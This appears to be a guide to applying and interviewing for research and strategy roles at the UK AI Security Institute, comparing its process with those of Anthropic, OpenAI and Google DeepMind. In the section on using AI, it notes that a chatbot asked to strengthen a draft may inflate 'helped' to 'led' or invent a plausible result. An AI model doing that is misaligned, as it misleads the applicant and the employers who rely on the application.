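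For both of these posts, AISI planned to sift on the CV alone if many people applied. Candidates who passed that sift could go to a full sift or straight to an interview or assessment, so the statement might play no part in shortlisting. Because applicants can't know in advance how many others will apply, the CV should include at least a line of evidence for every essential criterion.

Some AISI applications have no personal statement. For example, the form on AISI's *Expression of Interest* page for its cyber and autonomous systems team has space for a CV but not a covering letter.

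An academic CV, with its long list of publications, is poorly suited to this kind of application. Civil Service Careers recommends keeping the CV to one or two pages, listing only the outputs relevant to the role and describing them so that a non-expert can understand them. Defra's *how to improve civil service job applications and ace your interviews* (2023), from the environment department's digital team, suggests writing examples in STAR format in the CV itself, which in practice means a line or two each.

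If an applicant for the AI Risk Analysis Lead post has a paper on testing AI models for hacking ability, a non-specialist would learn very little from its title and venue. The applicant could instead write "Led four analysts measuring whether AI models could carry out cyber attacks, and briefed two government departments on the results", which is evidence for the criteria on leadership, analysing AI risks and building networks across government. A Research Scientist applicant should keep the titles of their best papers, because AISI lists peer-reviewed publications as one form of evidence, but should also say what they contributed and found.

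The Civil Service also says in its candidate overview that a department may ask for an anonymised CV, without the applicant's name, age or gender. A standard publication list would reveal the name, so the applicant would have to describe the papers without citing them.

### Using AI to write the application

In its adverts, AISI calls AI a useful tool and allows applicants to use it, but requires every example and statement to be truthful, accurate and taken from the applicant's own experience. Presenting AI-generated ideas or experiences as one's own counts as plagiarism. AISI may withdraw a plagiarised application, and the applicant may face disciplinary action if they are already a civil servant.

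Civil Service Careers' *A candidate's guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* is more specific. Applicants can use AI to:

- find the skills and behaviours in an advert
- arrange their own examples in STAR order
- check spelling, grammar and clarity
- make an answer more concise without changing its meaning

Applicants must not use AI to invent or inflate experience, to produce generic answers and paste them in, or to complete personality and ability tests. They also must not give an AI tool sensitive information about their organisation, such as figures or personal details, or use AI in live assessments, including interviews.

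A researcher can easily break the rule on sensitive information. Pasting an account of the scoring error into a chatbot, with the client's name and the unpublished pass rates, would break it even if the finished statement was entirely true. The researcher could instead use placeholders for the names and numbers, then put back whatever they are free to disclose.

Applicants can also exaggerate by accident. A chatbot asked to strengthen a draft may change "helped" to "led" or make up a plausible result. Applicants have to confirm that the application is true and accurate, so they should check each verb and number against what happened. It is probably safest for them to use AI only to edit a draft they wrote themselves, because the guidance doesn't say exactly how much of the wording AI may supply.

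AISI did encourage Strategy Lead candidates to use AI on one exercise, a ministerial briefing they prepared before the interview, and planned to ask which model and prompts they had used. Permission to use AI on one task doesn't extend to the rest of the process.

AISI says on its Expression of Interest page that its hiring team may use AI tools too, to summarise applications and prioritise them against the published criteria. It says that people make every decision and that it does not use AI tools to look for information about candidates elsewhere, including online. The April adverts and the August programme manager advert contain no such notice, so the practice may be new or limited to some vacancies.

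Applicants don't need to write differently for a machine, because an AI summary is more likely to include evidence clearly tied to a criterion, and a tired human reader is more likely to notice it. A link to a personal website or a list of publications is a poor substitute for describing the work in the CV, since an AI tool that doesn't look online won't follow it and a busy recruiter may not either.

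## Interviews at the institute compared with those at AI companies

A researcher who gets through AISI's sift can expect interviews much like those at an AI company. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) traces this to 2024, when AISI told the Commission that it wanted to hire some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who had firm expectations about how recruitment should work. The Commission let AISI appoint a small number of specialists as exceptions to fair and open competition, and later raised the limit. One condition was that AISI hold technical and behavioural interviews, which is probably why its research vacancies can include a behavioural interview without naming any behaviours.

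Departments use these exceptions to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period. AISI doesn't say which vacancies rely on them, so a candidate should ask whether the contract is fixed-term.

### The stages of a research application

For its Misuse Red Team, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. The order can change. In the *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* vacancy for the Model Transparency team, which closed in June 2026, the technical assessment came before the research interview. AISI doesn't publish its questions, so the best guides are its selection criteria and what companies ask at similar stages.

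The initial assessment is probably a review of the CV and application form, as it was in the Model Transparency process. The form may include a question about motivation. Applicants for the *Software Engineer* vacancy at the AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, were asked why they wanted to join. A good answer would name a piece of AISI's work and say what the applicant could add to it.

The screening call is likely to cover motivation, relevant experience and practical matters such as visas. In *ML/Research Engineer interviews 2025*, an engineer looking for work in the UK reports that six of 23 applications failed at the early conversations, which they had treated as a formality. The engineer then spent a couple of hours preparing a two-minute introduction. Candidates can also use the call to ask what the technical assessment involves and whether it allows AI tools.

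AISI's Model Transparency criteria called for research scientists who could choose productive directions, avoid dead ends and "poke holes in safety claims". In the research interview, an interviewer could test these skills by asking why the candidate chose a past project, or by describing a study and asking what is wrong with it. Candidates should reread their own papers first. One interviewer had read the engineer's papers and had to remind the engineer what was in them.

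Open-ended questions need a different kind of practice. The blog post *I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025) describes a 15-minute research discussion for a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The blogger thought in silence for about three minutes after the first of two open questions, and the application ended that day. The blogger would have done better to offer a few rough ideas aloud, then say which one to test first and what result would rule it out.

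The technical assessment may be an interview or a take-home coding test, according to AISI's careers page. The red-team and Model Transparency adverts both mention research code, PyTorch (a machine-learning library) and Inspect (a framework for evaluating models). A good way to practise is to build a small evaluation in Inspect and look for ways its scores could be wrong. *ML Job Interviews* (2026), by a researcher who took a job at Google DeepMind, recommends at least a month of regular study for company interviews and warns that very impressive researchers fail because they don't prepare. Its exercises include writing from scratch a training loop and a transformer (the architecture behind most language models).

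Questions in the behavioural interview will probably cover the personal qualities in the advert, which for Model Transparency included taking ownership, moving fast, and giving and receiving feedback. A candidate could prepare accounts of four or five events, including a disagreement, a failure and a time when criticism changed their mind. They can often use the same event to answer several questions.

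The final interview may cover AI policy and the candidate's reasons for wanting to work in government. A candidate should be able to say which of AISI's projects seem most useful and which they would question.

### The Strategy Lead process

AISI planned three stages for the Strategy Lead role. The first was a 20-minute screening interview about the candidate's interest in the job, understanding of AISI's mission and relevant experience. The second, lasting 45 to 60 minutes, combined a discussion of a written task with a structured interview on the three named behaviours. The third was an informal conversation of 30 to 45 minutes with senior leaders. AISI called this a "fireside chat", but planned to use it to assess the candidate's approach to the job in more depth.

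For the task, AISI would send a short scenario in advance and ask for a ministerial briefing of up to two pages on a topical AI issue. It wanted to see whether candidates could explain technical details to a non-expert, set the issue in its political and security context, and structure advice for a senior decision-maker. If the scenario were a newspaper report that a new model had helped a teenager break into a hospital's computers, a researcher might begin with how the model did it. But a minister facing questions in Parliament the next day would first need to know what to say, what the government should do, and how much of the story officials had confirmed.

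AISI encouraged candidates to use AI on the briefing and planned to question them about how they used it, so it helps to save the prompts and note where the AI tool was wrong. A good answer might be: "I asked it for the strongest objections to my recommendation. One was that the regulator could fine the company, but I couldn't find any such power, so I took that out." This shows judgement, unlike "I used it to improve the wording."

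If the briefing takes 20 minutes, the second stage leaves only about 8 to 13 minutes for each behaviour, including follow-up questions. For the AI Risk Analysis Lead role, AISI instead made the written exercise a separate stage and allowed 50 minutes for the behavioural interview.

### Behaviour, strengths and technical questions

For a behaviour question, interviewers usually ask about one past event, such as "Tell me about a time you made a decision without all the information you wanted." The candidate should choose a single decision and explain what was missing, what they did about it and what happened. An answer that begins "I generally try to gather as much data as I can" describes a habit and gives the panel little to mark. Civil Service interviewers may also ask hypothetical questions, such as what the candidate would do if a colleague wanted to publish a doubtful result. The candidate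 then has to say what they would do, but can support the answer with a brief past example.

A strengths question, such as "Do you prefer starting projects or finishing them?", is about what someone enjoys and does naturally. A good answer might be "I prefer finishing them. I like the last week, when I'm looking for mistakes, and I often check other people's reports too. Last month I found a wrong figure in one." This short answer shows skill, enjoyment and regular practice.

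Candidates should think about their preferences beforehand but not rehearse answers. The Home Office's *Interviews and clearance* says that the department is most interested in instinctive responses, and DBT also advises against over-rehearsing. The Office of Rail and Road, a regulator, says on its *Success Profiles* page that it doesn't advertise which strengths it will test because it wants natural answers. Applicants for research roles at AISI will rarely need this advice, because the adverts for those roles don't mention strengths.

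A candidate should answer a technical question with knowledge or a solution rather than a story about past work. An interviewer might ask, "Model A passed 62% of 200 tasks and model B passed 58%. Is A better?" A good answer would be that these results don't settle it. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point gap. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the candidate should compare them task by task, which may give a more precise answer. The candidate could also ask whether both models had the same tools and number of attempts.

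DBT links its scores for technical skills to fixed proficiency levels, which affect the salary it offers. AISI may not do the same. It said in both the April Research Scientist advert and the red-team advert that the role was outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology staff.

### Follow-up questions about the scoring error

In an interview, the researcher who found the scoring error can tell the story more briefly than in writing:

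> About ten days before a report was due, I found that our scoring program was counting some failures as successes, so the figure we'd already presented was too high. The client couldn't wait for us to repeat every test, so I decided to repeat only the 80 tests of the type that had gone wrong. I asked two colleagues what was wrong with that plan. One was worried about the other scores, so I checked some of those by hand. We delivered the report on time with a corrected figure of 33% instead of 41%, and the client used it to choose their security measures.

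This answer is in STAR order and takes less than a minute. It sounds natural because the sentences are short and the candidate doesn't announce each part ("My task was..."). An answer is easier to keep natural if the candidate remembers the main facts (the deadline, the options, the objection and the result) instead of learning a script. Practising from the middle of the answer also helps, since interviewers interrupt.

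The short version leaves out the senior colleague who wanted to keep 41%. That may be fine in a conversational interview, because the interviewer can ask whether anyone disagreed. In a structured interview on Making Effective Decisions, the candidate should mention the disagreement unprompted, because standing by an unpopular decision is part of the Grade 7 description.

| Likely follow-up | A good answer |
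|---|---|
| Which parts did you do yourself? | I found the error, chose which tests to repeat and told the client. A colleague ran the tests. |
| Why was it enough to check 50 of the other 320 scores? | It didn't prove they were all right. I chose 50 at random and found no errors, and the fault seemed to affect only one type of test. With more time I'd have checked more. |
| How did the senior colleague react when you refused to keep 41%? | She was afraid we'd look careless. I showed her three of the wrongly scored tests, and she agreed to correct the figure. |
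| What if the repeated tests had not confirmed 33%? | I'd have told the client straight away and explained how uncertain the result was. There wouldn't have been time to find the cause. |
| What would you do differently? | I'd check some scores by hand before presenting any figure. I do that now. |

A researcher who has prepared only the story could struggle with the question about the 50 scores. If 6% of the other 320 scores were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. Those 19 or so wrong scores could move the overall result by almost five percentage points. A technical interviewer may well work this out, and a candidate who had called the check conclusive would look careless.

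Company interviewers press for detail too. One asked the engineer in *ML/Research Engineer interviews 2025* to describe a project in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, but the engineer had forgotten some of it. Google DeepMind advises candidates who don't know something to say they're not sure, ask questions and explain their reasoning. That is good advice at AISI as well, though confidentiality may limit what a candidate can reveal about past work.

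### How AI companies interview

Like the civil service, Google DeepMind recommends STAR to candidates. It describes many of its interviews as competency-based and promises to assess every candidate on "clearly defined criteria". A researcher who has prepared for DeepMind's behavioural questions has already done much of the preparation for AISI's.

Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* and OpenAI's *Interview guide* describe similar mixes of skills tests and conversations. The table compares them with AISI's research posts.

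| | AISI research posts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills tests | One or two, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test | Live coding, in which candidates may look things up | One or more, such as pair coding, a take-home project or a technical test | Skills interviews |
| Interviews | Two to four | No number given | Introductory calls, then four to six hours of final interviews | Initial, skills and final interviews |
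| Feedback | After an interview or assessment, according to the April adverts | None | No promise of any | As quickly as possible |
| References | No mention in the adverts | No mention on the hiring page | Possible after the final interviews | No mention in the guide |

Candidates' accounts add some detail, but each describes one person's experience, and the processes change. In 2025 the engineer had six interviews at DeepMind, covering deep-learning basics, coding, machine-learning knowledge and system design, along with two general discussions. The researcher who joined DeepMind in 2026 advises expecting three to eight technical interviews, depending on the company, and distinguishes ordinary behavioural questions from conversations about research interests and where the field is going. AISI seems to make the same distinction between its behavioural and research interviews.

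Anthropic's fellowship process in early 2025 was more demanding than its general hiring page suggests. The blog Fail. Learn. Repeat. describes a 90-minute automated coding test and an hour of live coding before the research discussion, with a five-hour take-home task and a one-hour culture interview due to follow. Anthropic asked the blogger's referees for written comments around the time of the live coding, then tried to arrange calls with them, so it makes sense for applicants there to warn referees early.

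Companies may ask about values on the application form as well as at interview. Anthropic publishes seven principles, including "Do the simple thing that works", and in 2025 its application form included the question "Why Anthropic?" and a note that great answers were often 200 to 400 words long. A candidate could prepare for a culture interview by finding an event that fits each principle, much as a Strategy Lead candidate matches events to behaviours. Unlike the behaviours, Anthropic's principles are each a paragraph long at most and don't vary with seniority.

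The rules on AI are also fairly similar. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had barred applicants from using AI and then reversed the ban within months. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* now lets applicants use AI to refine a first draft and prepare for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says so. DeepMind has a similar rule, and Government Digital and Data's *Prepare for your interview* repeats, for technical applicants, the civil service's ban on AI in live assessments. That ban doesn't cover AISI's ministerial briefing, because candidates write it before the interview. Candidates should ask whether they can use AI in a take-home coding test, because the research adverts don't specify this and AISI wanted Model Transparency staff who could supervise AI agents and verify their work.

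AISI's hiring process for research roles most resembles an AI company's in its separate research interview, skills tests and number of stages. An ordinary civil service interview lasts 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Success Profiles*. But departments test practical skills too, and DBT says software developers and data analysts often do a hands-on exercise. AISI also shares some of the civil service's caution, particularly over security checks.

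Hiring speed is another reason not to exaggerate the contrast. The Civil Service Commission wrote that AI specialists normally go from application to starting work in one week. Some start-ups may manage that, but DeepMind says its interviews alone take 4 to 10 weeks, and the engineer searched almost full-time for about three months to get three offers.

### What candidates say about AISI's interviews

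First-hand accounts of AISI's interviews are scarce. Glassdoor's *AI Security Institute Interview Questions* has a few anonymous, undated entries. One only describes what its writer expected to happen, and another mentions a friendly chat with a recruiter and then one with the hiring manager.

The most useful entry describes three stages, with mostly behavioural questions in the first two and a discussion of AI with leaders in the third. One question was how the media exaggerates the threats of AI. The candidate found the process lengthy, had to rearrange work at short notice, and received only numerical feedback on a scale from 1 to 7, which matches the usual civil service scale. The candidate also complained that few questions concerned operations or finance, which suggests the job was in operations, so the entry is weak evidence about how AISI scores researchers.

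### Adjustments, feedback and vetting

Disabled candidates can ask for changes to the process, such as more time or questions in advance (the latter is one of DBT's examples). It is best to ask on the application form. According to the Civil Service's *Reasonable adjustments*, a recruiter should then contact them to agree what they need, and candidates who realise later that they need help can write to the contact named in the advert. A researcher who processes spoken questions slowly might ask for written copies during a technical interview. DSIT's *Disability Confident Scheme (DCS) and Workplace Adjustments* covers adjustments and the scheme for disabled applicants who meet a job's minimum criteria.

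Candidates who need adjustments should ask for them again if they reach a vetting interview. The *Reasonable Adjustments guide for Vetting Applicants* (2023) lists written questions and extra breaks as possible adjustments, but vetting officers cannot provide the questions in advance.

Since AISI gives no feedback at the sift, an unsuccessful interview may be the first chance to learn why an application fell short. If the feedback is only a set of numbers, the candidate can ask which criterion scored lowest and what evidence was missing. AISI said in its April Research Scientist advert that people who narrowly missed the benchmark, and so didn't make the reserve list, might still be offered a similar job at a lower grade. Anthropic asks unsuccessful candidates to wait 12 months before reapplying, unless their experience or skills change materially.

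Vetting can delay or prevent a candidate's start even after they pass the final interview. AISI usually requires at least two years' UK residence for both the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, while the Home Office's guide is three years for the first and five for the second. The Home Office says a shorter period doesn't automatically rule someone out, so a recent arrival should ask the recruiter before withdrawing. It also says pre-employment checks can take several weeks, and advises people not to resign from their current job until they have passed the checks and received a formal offer.
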